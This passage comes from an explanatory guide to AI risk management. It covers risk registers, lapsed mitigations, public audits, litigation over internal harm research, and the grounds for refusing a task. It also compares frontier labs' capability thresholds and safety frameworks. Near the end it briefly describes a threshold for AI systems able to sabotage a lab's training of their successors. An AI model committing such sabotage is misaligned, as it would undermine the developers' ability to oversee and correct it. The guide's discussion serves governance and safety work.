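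The row for the stage due probably matters most. If the team had written "by the third quarter" instead and fallen behind in August, the date would pass without consequence, because customers are waiting for new features, not this test. The person worried about refusals would then have to persuade everyone else to delay the pilot. When the deadline is a release gate, the person who wants to start the pilot has to produce the test result. The team still needs someone who reads the register at the gate and can block the pilot.

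The last row makes the gate easier to enforce. If the only penalty for a late safeguard is cancelling the pilot, managers will be tempted to make an exception. Switching off the ward totals removes only one feature, and staff can still see the prediction for each patient. The team agrees to this before anyone promises the hospital a date.

Some mitigations, such as monitoring refusals, can happen only after release, so the team can't make release conditional on completing them. It has to set a later checkpoint instead. For example, it could make expansion from one hospital to five depend on the first three months of refusal records.

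### How plans get lost

A complete entry can still lapse if the people who inherit it don't understand it. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how developers hand a technical plan to colleagues who are supposed to look for harms in it. They began with one-hour sessions with eight US practitioners (four developers, two product managers and two designers). Five described inefficient communication between technical and non-technical staff. All eight thought someone with technical expertise should write the first plan, partly because others may misjudge what is feasible ("My PM often overestimates what the model can achieve," one said). But three said it was hard to put technical specifications into terms their colleagues could evaluate.

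The participants mostly used JIRA, Asana and Google Docs, which are good for tracking tasks or writing text. According to Wu and colleagues, these tools either had no place for a discussion of harms or took a long time to set up for one. A year later, a team might find the ticket "remove occupancy from admissions screen" in such a system but no record of the reason for it. A new designer who gets complaints about the missing figure could then restore it in good faith.

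The researchers built a tool in which a developer describes each stage of a project in its own block, and colleagues attach their concerns to the relevant block. They tested it with 18 other practitioners in six teams of three. The developer in each team wrote plans for systems based on real AI incidents, and a product manager and a designer then reviewed them. With the full tool, which also used a language model to simulate the views of affected people, reviewers found an average of 5.6 problems, compared with 1.9 when they used a Google document containing an existing harm worksheet. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which tool each problem had been found with, rated the problems found with the full tool as somewhat more likely to occur but no more severe.

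This is good evidence that a clearer handoff helps people find harms. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone would fix them, because the teammates were strangers who worked separately for about 15 minutes on each plan and never built anything. The tool also mainly helps developers pass knowledge to reviewers, but planned mitigations have to get back to the developers, who must then keep track of them. Wu and colleagues leave support for this to future work and suggest adding ways to allocate tasks and track milestones.

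Staff turnover makes the problem worse. For *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. Both projects had lost knowledge as people came and went, and three successive teams had worked on the housing system. One user of that system struggled to answer questions about work they had done long before. At the private firm, no central team set standards for documentation, so each team lead decided what to write down.

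It was also hard to determine who was responsible for each task. Four of the 11 had held more than one role, and the three who built the housing system were each its designer, developer and deployer, so assigning a fix to "the developer" would not identify one person. Kim and colleagues propose a matrix showing how much responsibility each person has at each stage, and repeated visits by outside assessors who check whether the team has followed their earlier recommendations. If it hasn't, the assessors look for the obstacle and revise their advice. A lawyer at a large car company doubted that any organisation they had worked with would agree to outside assessment. The study relied on interviews and looked back at existing projects, so it can show how plans get lost but can't measure how often this happens.

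Model updates can undo a completed mitigation. Suppose the hospital's staff pass the simulation in July, and in October the developers retrain HEROS to predict full wards more often. Staff may now hear the warning every day instead of once a month, which makes the July result much less informative. Under Microsoft's form, retraining alone might not lead to a new review until the annual update. A simple precaution is to record the model version beside each test result and reopen the entry when the version changes. The team can rerun automated tests after every change, but it can't gather 20 admissions staff every week, so it has to decide in advance which changes are large enough to justify repeating the simulation.

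A plan can also be empty from the start because the team wrote it to satisfy a form. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations may use assessments for "performative compliance". In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that prioritises employment-insurance work, the department had to explain how it would keep the system to its stated purpose. Its answer begins by saying that "strict adherence" to official guidelines is crucial before deployment. The answer may well be sincere, but nobody could later check whether the department had followed the guidelines strictly.

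### Audits of promised safeguards

Canada should be a good place to check whether departments carry out the mitigations they plan, because much of the paperwork is public. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score places a system at one of four impact levels. Each level has required safeguards, such as a human making the final decision at the two highest levels. Since the 2023 amendments, departments have had to publish both the assessment and the findings of any required peer review before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes. The peer reviewers are experts in the field who check the assessment and its supporting documents, according to a Government of Canada guide (2025).

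A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points gets 15% taken off its risk score, which can move the system to a lower level with fewer requirements. A department that completes the questionnaire at the design stage may get credit for mitigations it only plans to make, so the second round, before production, is especially important.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to monitor outcomes and compliance on a schedule after launch. But no published audit appears to have checked whether departments carried out the mitigations they promised in their federal assessments. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that quality improves when lawyers and subject experts take part. Even a well-written plan can lapse, however. *Bureaucratic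 Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations implement them.

The best audit evidence comes from Ontario. Its ministries complete a workbook on the risks of each proposed AI project, a steering committee endorses the project, and a council of technology executives approves it. The last step is to track the project after approval. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which covers January to November 2025, the Auditor General of Ontario found that the responsible ministry had not yet set any roles, guidelines or timelines for this tracking.

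The auditors also looked at a facial-recognition service that will let residents prove their identity online. Ontario's directive requires testing on representative data. The vendor's 2022 test involved 214 people, a group the vendor's own report called "too small", and a 2023 test of whether the system could detect impostors covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. Although the ministry already had the vendor's report, it had not challenged these limits and had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after launch.

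The province's purchase of AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded appointments, shows how a buyer can accept a promise in place of a safeguard. Bidders had to supply security documents or say when they would. All 20 approved vendors declared that they kept the necessary documents, but 11 had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five had supplied no assessment of threats and privacy. Evaluators also found errors in every approved vendor's test notes, and 12 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

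The scoring allowed this because accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 available points, bias controls for 10 and security for 63, with no minimum for any of them. A vendor that scored zero on all three could still get 437 points, above the pass mark of 371. After purchase, the main safeguard was guidance telling doctors to check the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended minimum scores, evidence of bias testing, and a sign-off feature in the software, which would let the province see whether doctors were at least recording a check.

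The ministry accepted all the recommendations addressed to it, and the purchasing agency accepted four of its five and part of the other. The auditors examined one government over 11 months and did not calculate what share of planned mitigations it had carried out. Still, in each case somebody had written down a requirement or a weakness, and the project moved forward without anyone having to show that they had dealt with it.

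### Written findings as evidence in court

A specific entry is easier to enforce but more damaging if it leaks or is used in court. If the hospital had gone ahead without the safeguard, an opposing lawyer could cite "High: delay could cause permanent injury or death" as evidence that it knew of the risk. Companies therefore have some reason to keep their records vague, or not to look for harms at all.

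The recent cases against Meta show how serious this can be. They concern social media, but they depend on the same kind of document, a company's own research on how its product might hurt people. Batt (2026) reports in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* that in March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading people about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. Days later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media as a small child. Both companies said they would appeal.

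Meta had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier to study its effects on users. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes how their work became a liability. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the internal findings seemed to contradict the company's public image. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had already made some of the research public by leaking internal documents in 2021. Since then, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, concern has grown that companies will do less sensitive research or restrict access to it, and AI developers that study their own models face the same choice.

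In NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026), Haugen said Meta had weighed the pros and cons of different designs and repeatedly chosen profit over safety. Meta disputes the verdicts against it and says that teenagers' mental health is complex. An accusation like Haugen's is very hard to test unless someone wrote down the options and the reasons for rejecting them. Such a record can also help a company by showing that it took a risk seriously and acted on it.

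Involving lawyers offers only limited protection against disclosure. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not if the company used the advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied this exception in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over teenagers' mental health. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that Williams found Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work to reduce the company's liability. Meta described the documents as routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, but had to hand over four of them, dated from November 2022 to July 2023.

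The ruling decided whether the District could see the documents, and the judge needed to find only probable cause, well short of proof of fraud. Business groups asked a higher court to reverse it, arguing that it expanded the exception. On 16 July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene because the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). The ruling therefore stands, though the appeals court did not fully endorse it.

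HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026), which gives legal advice to US employers, recommends separating the everyday work of running an AI tool from the legal analysis of whether it could lead to a lawsuit. Lawyers' memos and legal risk assessments go in a separate, marked channel, and claiming privilege over everything may backfire. A risk register is mostly everyday work, so a team should probably assume an opposing lawyer will one day read it.

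That is a reason to write carefully, but the entries don't have to be vague. In the hospital example, the note that the likelihood is "a guess based on talks with four nurses" makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the team knew how often patients would be refused. The most dangerous entry for a company is probably one that lists a serious harm and a planned safeguard, with no sign that anyone carried out the safeguard. A company can avoid such an entry by doing the work or by never writing the entry down. If it writes nothing down, its employees can still testify about what they knew, and it will have no record of anything it did to protect people.

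## What makes a task too risky to pursue?

A risk register is useful once a team has decided to build something. Before that, the team has to decide whether to take on the task at all, and the playbook by Smith and colleagues leaves this to the team's judgement. Laws, company policies and academic critics offer six grounds for saying no:

1. A government or the company itself has banned or restricted the use.
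2. The output doesn't measure what it claims to measure.
3. The system would hurt people even if it were accurate.
4. The task needs better performance than any model can reach.
5. The risk left after mitigation is more than the organisation will accept.
6. The benefits don't outweigh the harms, or a method without AI would do the job.

It makes sense to consider the grounds for rejecting a task in roughly this order, because a team can look up a ban in an afternoon but could spend months weighing benefits against harms and still disagree.

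### Banned and restricted uses

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some practices outright. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. They prohibit scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, scraping photos indiscriminately to build facial-recognition databases, inferring the emotions of workers or students (except for medical or safety reasons), and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. They also prohibit using biometric data, such as a photo of a face, to infer someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

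The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules, added to this list. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without the person's consent, and child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

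If a task is banned, the team doesn't have to argue about how likely the harm is, and a junior engineer can cite the law to a senior manager. But lawmakers have to define the task, which is difficult for tools with many uses. An app that only undresses people in photos is easy to define, but an ordinary image generator can do the same thing if its safeguards are weak. For some providers, the new ban therefore depends partly on whether they have taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. These could include filtering the training data or checking the outputs, so the developer still has to assess mitigations.

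The bans also have gaps. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, points out that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. The Act exempts scientific research, so a university may be able to train a model that nobody could lawfully sell. Lawmakers also often act after the harm has started. They passed the nudification ban while the Commission and the British and Irish regulators were investigating sexualised images from tools such as X's Grok. A team's idea may therefore be missing from the list only because it hasn't caused a scandal yet.

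Companies also have their own lists. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI keeps a list of Restricted Uses, which teams must consult every time they complete or review an impact assessment because it changes. A Restricted Use typically comes with limits on development or deployment, which may be less strict than a ban. Microsoft left the list out of its public guide, so outsiders can't compare it with what the company sells.

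Google made its list public. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
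- anything whose purpose conflicts with human rights or the generally agreed rules of international law.

The item on overall harm was a weak prohibition, because Google would still proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three were firmer, although Google warned on its website that the list "may evolve".

In February 2025, Google removed the list. *Responsible AI*, its post announcing the change, described AI as a general-purpose technology and cited global competition for AI leadership. Google now promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess case by case whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights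 "almost meaningless". Google (2026) still says the revised principles guide its work.

About 14 months after the removal, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the agreement states the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

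The old list might not have prevented this deal, because Gemini's principal purpose isn't to injure people and Google said in 2018 that it would continue to work with the military in other areas. Google can still turn down weapons work without the list. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But without a published list, employees and customers can't point to a broken promise and have to guess how the company weighed each case. The company can change its policy whenever it likes, with or without a list.

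### Outputs that don't measure what they claim to

A camera can detect fairly reliably whether someone is smiling. A better camera won't help a product that claims to detect happiness, because happiness is an internal state and people also smile when they are nervous or serving customers. Microsoft's guide uses almost the same example of a system that is not fit for purpose.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, say a predictive algorithm has a validity problem if it doesn't predict the quantity people think it predicts. If developers use arrests as a stand-in for crime, for example, their model could predict re-arrest well but reoffending badly.

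Coston and colleagues treat validity as a prerequisite for values such as fairness. A team that equalises error rates between groups achieves little if it measures errors against the wrong outcome. They also criticise checklists that ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release, because these are built on the assumption that the team will "deploy by default". They would rather the team discuss whether a model is appropriate in the setting at all.

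*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, argues that public debates about the ethics of an AI product often proceed as if the product works, when it may not. The paper classifies the ways products fail and puts conceptually impossible tasks in their own category. One example is predicting from a photo of someone's face whether they are a criminal. The photo doesn't contain that information, and more training data won't change that.

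Few cases are this clear, since nearly every useful measure is a stand-in for something else. Universities use school grades, for example, even though grades are an imperfect measure of learning. Checking a stand-in against another measure can help a team judge how good it is. Coston and colleagues describe research on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts foster placement as a stand-in for harm to a child. The tool's scores also identified children with a heightened risk of going to hospital with an injury, which gives the choice some support. A team can't run this check before it has a model, but it can ask whether another measure exists. That measure may have the same flaw as the first, as convictions would if a team used them to check arrests.

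Validity also depends on what the developer claims. A smile detector is valid in a camera that waits until everyone is smiling. A lack of validity is therefore often a reason to drop the claim and the uses that rely on it, rather than the model.

### Accurate models that hurt people

Smith and colleagues tell teams to ask whether a model could harm people "regardless of if it fails or succeeds". Suppose an employer wants to predict from office messages which workers are about to join a union. If the model is wrong, some people lose promotions for no reason, and if it is right, the employer can find the organisers and fire them. More data and better training would make those firings more likely, so the team can't fix the problem with its usual methods.

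This reason is weaker when the harm depends on who has the system. Accurate face recognition lets someone unlock a phone and lets a police force identify everyone at a protest. A company that keeps control of the model can sell it for phones and refuse to sell it to the police, but it can't restrict who uses the model once it has published the weights.

Some accurate systems harm people for good reasons, as a bank's fraud detector harms fraudsters. To reject a task on this ground, a team needs to decide which harms are wrongful, and it can't determine that from accuracy figures.

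### Performance out of reach

A team can use the AI Mismatch matrices to compare the performance a task needs with what a model can probably achieve. If there is a gap, the team may be able to close it by changing the task, as Allegheny County did when it used a similar prediction to offer voluntary help. If the team can't close the gap this way, it has a reason to stop.

A better model can't recover information that its inputs don't contain. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of about 4,000 families would turn out, using thousands of facts about each. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables. Models have improved so quickly that it is risky in 2026 to claim that no model can do a task, and newer methods might do somewhat better on this one. But a survey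 taken when a child is nine doesn't record an eviction that happens the following year.

If performance is low because the model is weak, the team can record the date and reassess the task in a year. Waiting for the next model probably won't help if the necessary facts don't exist yet or nobody has collected them.

### Residual risk above the organisation's tolerance

Under NIST's framework, when a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently ...". The framework's examples are significant impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks.

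NIST's condition for stopping is more useful late in a project than early, because most systems can't cause severe harm while they are still only an idea. NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, so the organisation decides what counts as unacceptable. The word "until" makes stopping a pause rather than a permanent refusal. Microsoft makes a similar promise in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). If it finds a risk in one of its most capable models that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its methods improve.

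Many organisations compare risks with their tolerance on a severity-likelihood grid. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, multiply the ratings, and stop if the result is above some limit. To do this they have to divide probabilities and harms into bands. Suppose a team gives a likelihood of 1 to anything under 1%, 2 to anything from 1% up to 10%, and 3 to anything from 10% up to 50%. For severity, it gives a 1 if fewer than 10 people would get hurt, a 2 for 10 to 99 people, and a 3 for 100 to 999. It then considers two projects:

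| | Chance of the harm | People hurt if it happens | Grid score | Average number hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 9% (rated 2) | 90 (rated 2) | 4 | 8.1 |
| Project B | 11% (rated 3) | 10 (rated 2) | 6 | 1.1 |

If the limit is 5, the team cancels Project B and builds Project A, which would hurt more than seven times as many people on average. This happens because the grid treats 10 people and 90 people as the same but 9% and 11% as different. If the team had put the boundary at 12% instead of 10%, both projects would score 4 and go ahead.

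Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When the common harms are mild and the rare ones severe, they can do worse than choosing at random. A team can still use a matrix to start a discussion, as long as it keeps the underlying estimates of likelihood and severity beside the scores.

It can also be unclear whose risk tolerance should count. NIST lists industry practice, organisational values and legal requirements among the influences on risk tolerance. With HEROS, the hospital would set the tolerance, but patients would bear most of the risk. A patient who lost a bed too early might reasonably object that someone else had accepted that risk for them.

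### Small benefits and simpler alternatives

A task can pass all of these tests and still not be worth doing. NIST advises organisations to weigh risks against benefits and to consider viable alternatives without AI. Microsoft asks teams how people solve the problem now and what evidence will show that the new system is better. A team whose job is to build AI products can easily skip these questions.

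The most sweeping use of this ground comes from Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*. By predictive optimization they mean using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about those people on that basis. Examples include deciding whom to hire, lend to or release before trial. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and looked at eight applications in detail. They found the same seven flaws in all eight:

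- A good prediction doesn't show which action would help.
- The target often differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Life outcomes are hard to predict.
- Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance between groups.
- People have little chance to contest a decision.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

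Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which critics have to show that a product is harmful. Wang and colleagues chose the eight applications themselves, which makes the uniform result a little less striking, but the examples are well-known types of system.

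Missed court dates illustrate the point about helpful actions. A court could train a model to predict who won't turn up, and judges could jail those people before trial. But many people forget or misunderstand the summons. In New York, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) tested a clearer summons form, which cut missed appearances by 13%, and text-message reminders, which cut them by 21%. The summonses were for minor offences, so reminders may work less well for people facing years in prison. Still, a team that starts by trying to predict who will miss court could easily overlook reminders.

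This ground for rejecting a task favors the existing process. If the new system is considered illegitimate by default, the old process stays in place, however bad it is. A fair comparison would put both to the same test, but Wang and colleagues apply the burden of proof only to the algorithm.

### Two tasks from the playbook

Smith and colleagues' examples of problematic tasks include one that fails almost every test and one that is harder to judge.

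The first example is a model that predicts sexual orientation from photos. Two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, trained it on photos from a dating site and published the results in 2018. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time. The figure for women was 71%. The second example is a model that predicts prison terms from the facts of a criminal case. Its developers intended it for research, not for use in court.

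| Ground | Sexual orientation from faces | Prison terms from case facts |
|---|---|---|
| Banned or restricted | The AI Act bans the use, but exempts research | The Act allows it, but treats aids for judges as high-risk |
| Valid output | Doubtful: the photos also show grooming and style | Valid for what past judges did, not for what is fair |
| Harmful if accurate | Yes, severely | Yes, if past sentences were unfair |
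| Performance within reach | No | Perhaps for research, probably not for sentencing |
| Residual risk | High, since nobody can control copies of the method | Depends on who gets the model |
| Benefits and alternatives | A warning about privacy, possible without a model | Finding bias in sentences, often possible with ordinary statistics |

Critics of the orientation model argue both that it doesn't work and that it would be dangerous if it did. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell argued in a 2018 essay that the model had mostly picked up on cues such as makeup, glasses and camera angle. Using survey data, they found that answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about these could predict orientation almost as well. If they are right, the model was relying mostly on how people present themselves on dating sites, not on the shape of their faces.

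People can still do a great deal of damage with an invalid model. Suppose a classifier somewhat better than the Stanford one correctly flags 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men. In a group of 10,000 men, 5% of them gay, it would flag 400 of the 500 gay men and 1,900 of the 9,500 straight men, so about five out of every six men flagged would be straight. In a country where homosexuality is illegal, the police might arrest all 2,300. A perfect model would spare the 1,900 straight men but expose the 100 gay men this one missed. Both results are unacceptable, so the team can drop the task without first settling how accurate the model is.

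The risk of the prison-term model depends much more on how it is used. A researcher might reasonably use it to look for judges whose sentences are unusually harsh, a benefit that Smith and colleagues acknowledge. The researcher would need a prediction of what judges normally do, which the model provides. If a court used the same prediction to recommend a sentence, it would treat past practice as correct, including any favouritism or racial bias in it. The resulting consistency would help some defendants but would give others the same unfair sentence every time.

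### The rule about foreseeable harm

Smith and colleagues reject the prison-term model even for research, because when people can foresee a harm, even an unintended one, it is "best practice to not pursue this task". They apply this principle to one example, but applied generally it would rule out nearly every task. For example, the developers of HEROS could foresee misleading predictions for poorer patients, and anyone building a spam filter can foresee that it will sometimes hide a job offer.

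The playbook doesn't follow the rule elsewhere either. It describes research on detecting fake reviews that also showed how to generate them, and recommends being aware of this misuse to find mitigations. It warns that text-to-image models could deprive artists of income, but doesn't advise against building them. Most of the playbook would be unnecessary if every foreseeable harm were a reason to stop, since there would be nothing left to mitigate.

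Their more specific argument about prison terms is better. They warn of mission creep, in which a model built to describe decisions ends up helping to make them. This has happened with COMPAS, commercial software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. A Wisconsin judge used it in sentencing, and Tim Brennan, one of its creators, later testified in the case that it wasn't designed for that, ProPublica reported in 2016. More than 60% of Americans live in a jurisdiction that uses a risk assessment tool, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2024).

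A narrower rule would be to drop a task when the foreseeable harm is severe and hard to reverse, the team couldn't prevent it after release, and the benefit is small or available in a safer way. This rule would allow HEROS, because the hospital can keep staff in charge of the beds and switch the system off. It would probably also allow the fake-review research, since websites need the detector and a fake review does limited damage. It would exclude the orientation model, which meets all three conditions.

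The prison-term model is harder to judge under this rule. If the researchers published its code, they couldn't stop a court from using it. But they could keep the model private, use it to study sentencing bias, and publish only the findings. That would preserve most of the benefit and make mission creep less likely, so rejecting the project entirely seems too strict. A team that wanted to publish a finished tool would have a much weaker case.

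The narrower rule is hard to apply because people are bad at judging the size and likelihood of harms in advance, but it requires less precision than a grid does. A team usually knows whether it could withdraw a system, even if it can't say whether the chance of harm is 2% or 20%.

### Objections to refusing a task

A common objection to abandoning a risky project is that someone else will build the system anyway. The Pentagon contracts are good evidence for this, because the military still got its AI from other companies after Anthropic refused terms that allow any lawful use. OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted those terms. Nolan reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic was then challenging in court.

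The objection that someone else will do the work anyway is stronger when others can easily replace what the team does. Google's 2018 principles listed whether a technology was unique or generally available as a factor. Refusing to build the tenth photo filter achieves very little, but refusing to publish the first working version of a dangerous method may delay others by years, because they won't know how to do it or even that it can be done. The objection also tends to become true if every company relies on it. A law that binds all companies is the most direct answer, at least where it applies.

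The Stanford researchers gave a different defence, saying that governments were already trying to detect sexual orientation from faces, so their work exposed a danger. Exposing dangers can be valuable, and computer security depends on people who look for flaws before criminals do. But Smith and colleagues point out that the researchers offered no support for their claim about governments, so they may have introduced the technique rather than exposed it.

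The comparison with security also fails because nobody can release a fix for people's faces. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can tell the company privately and give it time to fix the problem. Lawmakers could respond, and the EU did later ban this use, although there is no clear evidence that the study was the reason. A team that wants to expose a danger should therefore have evidence that the threat is real and show as little of the method as the warning requires.

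Refusing a task can also hurt people. If HEROS would have found beds for patients who otherwise waited in corridors, cancelling it harms those patients, though no incident database will list them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimates from past New York cases that using an algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no rise in missed court dates. This was a simulation, and real judges might have ignored the algorithm. But if the estimate is roughly right, refusing to use such an algorithm would leave thousands of people in jail who didn't need to be there.

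This is a serious objection to any rule that puts the whole burden of proof on the new system. Wang and colleagues could reply that the court has options other than an algorithm and an unaided judge, as the text messages show. That reply is convincing when the alternative exists and someone will pay for it. Otherwise, the team has to compare the system with what people get now, and should write down who loses if the project stops.

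Finally, people weigh harms differently. A novelist who can't afford an illustrator may welcome a text-to-image model, while an illustrator may see it as the end of their career, even if both agree on every fact about the model. Because of disagreements like this, Smith and colleagues decline to say whether most tasks are too risky to pursue.

*What is Legitimate Decision Support? (2022)* suggests a way to proceed without agreement on values. It proposes that decision support is legitimate if its provider can offer a justification that convinces the people it is dealing with, and has built that justification around an active search for as many and as diverse counterarguments as possible. The justification always remains provisional. On this view, COMPAS is a problem partly because its score rests on hidden assumptions and relevant criticisms of it were never properly answered.

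Under this test, a team deciding on a task would look for people who oppose it, especially those it might hurt, and answer their objections in writing. One weakness of the test is that a persuasive company can convince many people and still be wrong. The test also doesn't settle what the team should do if the illustrator remains unconvinced. Someone then has to decide whose losses count for more, and the illustrator should at least be able to find out who decided and why.

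## How do frontier labs decide when a model has no single task?

A team can apply the six grounds for refusing a task only if it knows what the task is. Microsoft's example team could list five uses for HEROS and judge each one. The developer of a frontier model sells one system that people use to write wedding speeches, repair payroll software and study viruses, and customers will think of many of its uses after release.

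A list of intended uses would also miss some of the worst dangers. "Answering questions about biology" covers both a student revising for an exam and someone trying to grow a pathogen in a garage. They may ask the same questions, so the developer can't reliably tell them apart by how they use the model. Frontier labs therefore concentrate on what a model can do, and assume that somebody will eventually try to misuse any dangerous ability.

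### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. A lab typically sets one by working back from a catastrophe:

1. It describes a threat, such as a small group releasing a deadly virus.
2. It asks what stops that group today, which might be a lack of expertise.
3. It defines the ability that would remove this obstacle.
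4. It tests for the ability, giving the model tools and sometimes extra training so that the tests don't underestimate it.
5. It decides which safeguards a model with that ability needs, and what happens if they aren't ready.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these documents typically include conditions for halting development and a schedule for evaluations.

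The schedule matters because a model keeps improving between tests. Under its early policy, Anthropic tested its models each time effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a factor of 4. It wanted the tests to trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still at least a factor of 6 below the dangerous level. Suppose a model with 1 unit of effective compute falls just short of triggering a warning. By the next test it may have reached 4 units, but the danger starts at about 6, so the lab should still catch it in time.

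The buffer calculation works only if the lab knows at what point a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic dropped its 6× buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

This decision is hard to make for biological risks. In explaining its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before the studies finish.

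Thresholds cover only a small part of what Smith and colleagues ask teams to consider. Anthropic's policy addresses catastrophic risks, and the company handles other concerns through its usage rules and separate research. A bioweapons test won't show whether a model writes weaker job references for some groups. A company that builds a hiring tool on the model still has to analyse that use itself.

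### What the labs promise, and who decides

The labs cannot test a model before training it, so their frameworks start with tests during or after training. The table compares three of these frameworks.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), with later additions | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | No fixed interval between tests | Since August 2026, monitoring of reinforcement learning with tools for its most capable models | Regular early-warning tests |
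| Internal use | A public analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Assessment of significant agents, even if only staff use them | A safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Release | A public analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Sufficient safeguards before the release of a High model | A safety review if the model has reached a critical level |
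| Main promise | To keep its present protections, and to delay in two particular situations | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, without sufficient safeguards | No general release until an internal body accepts the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal safety councils |

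Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known types and one for inventing new ones. The third covers AI systems that have enough access and independence to commit sabotage, for example by interfering with how Anthropic trains their successors. The fourth covers models that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

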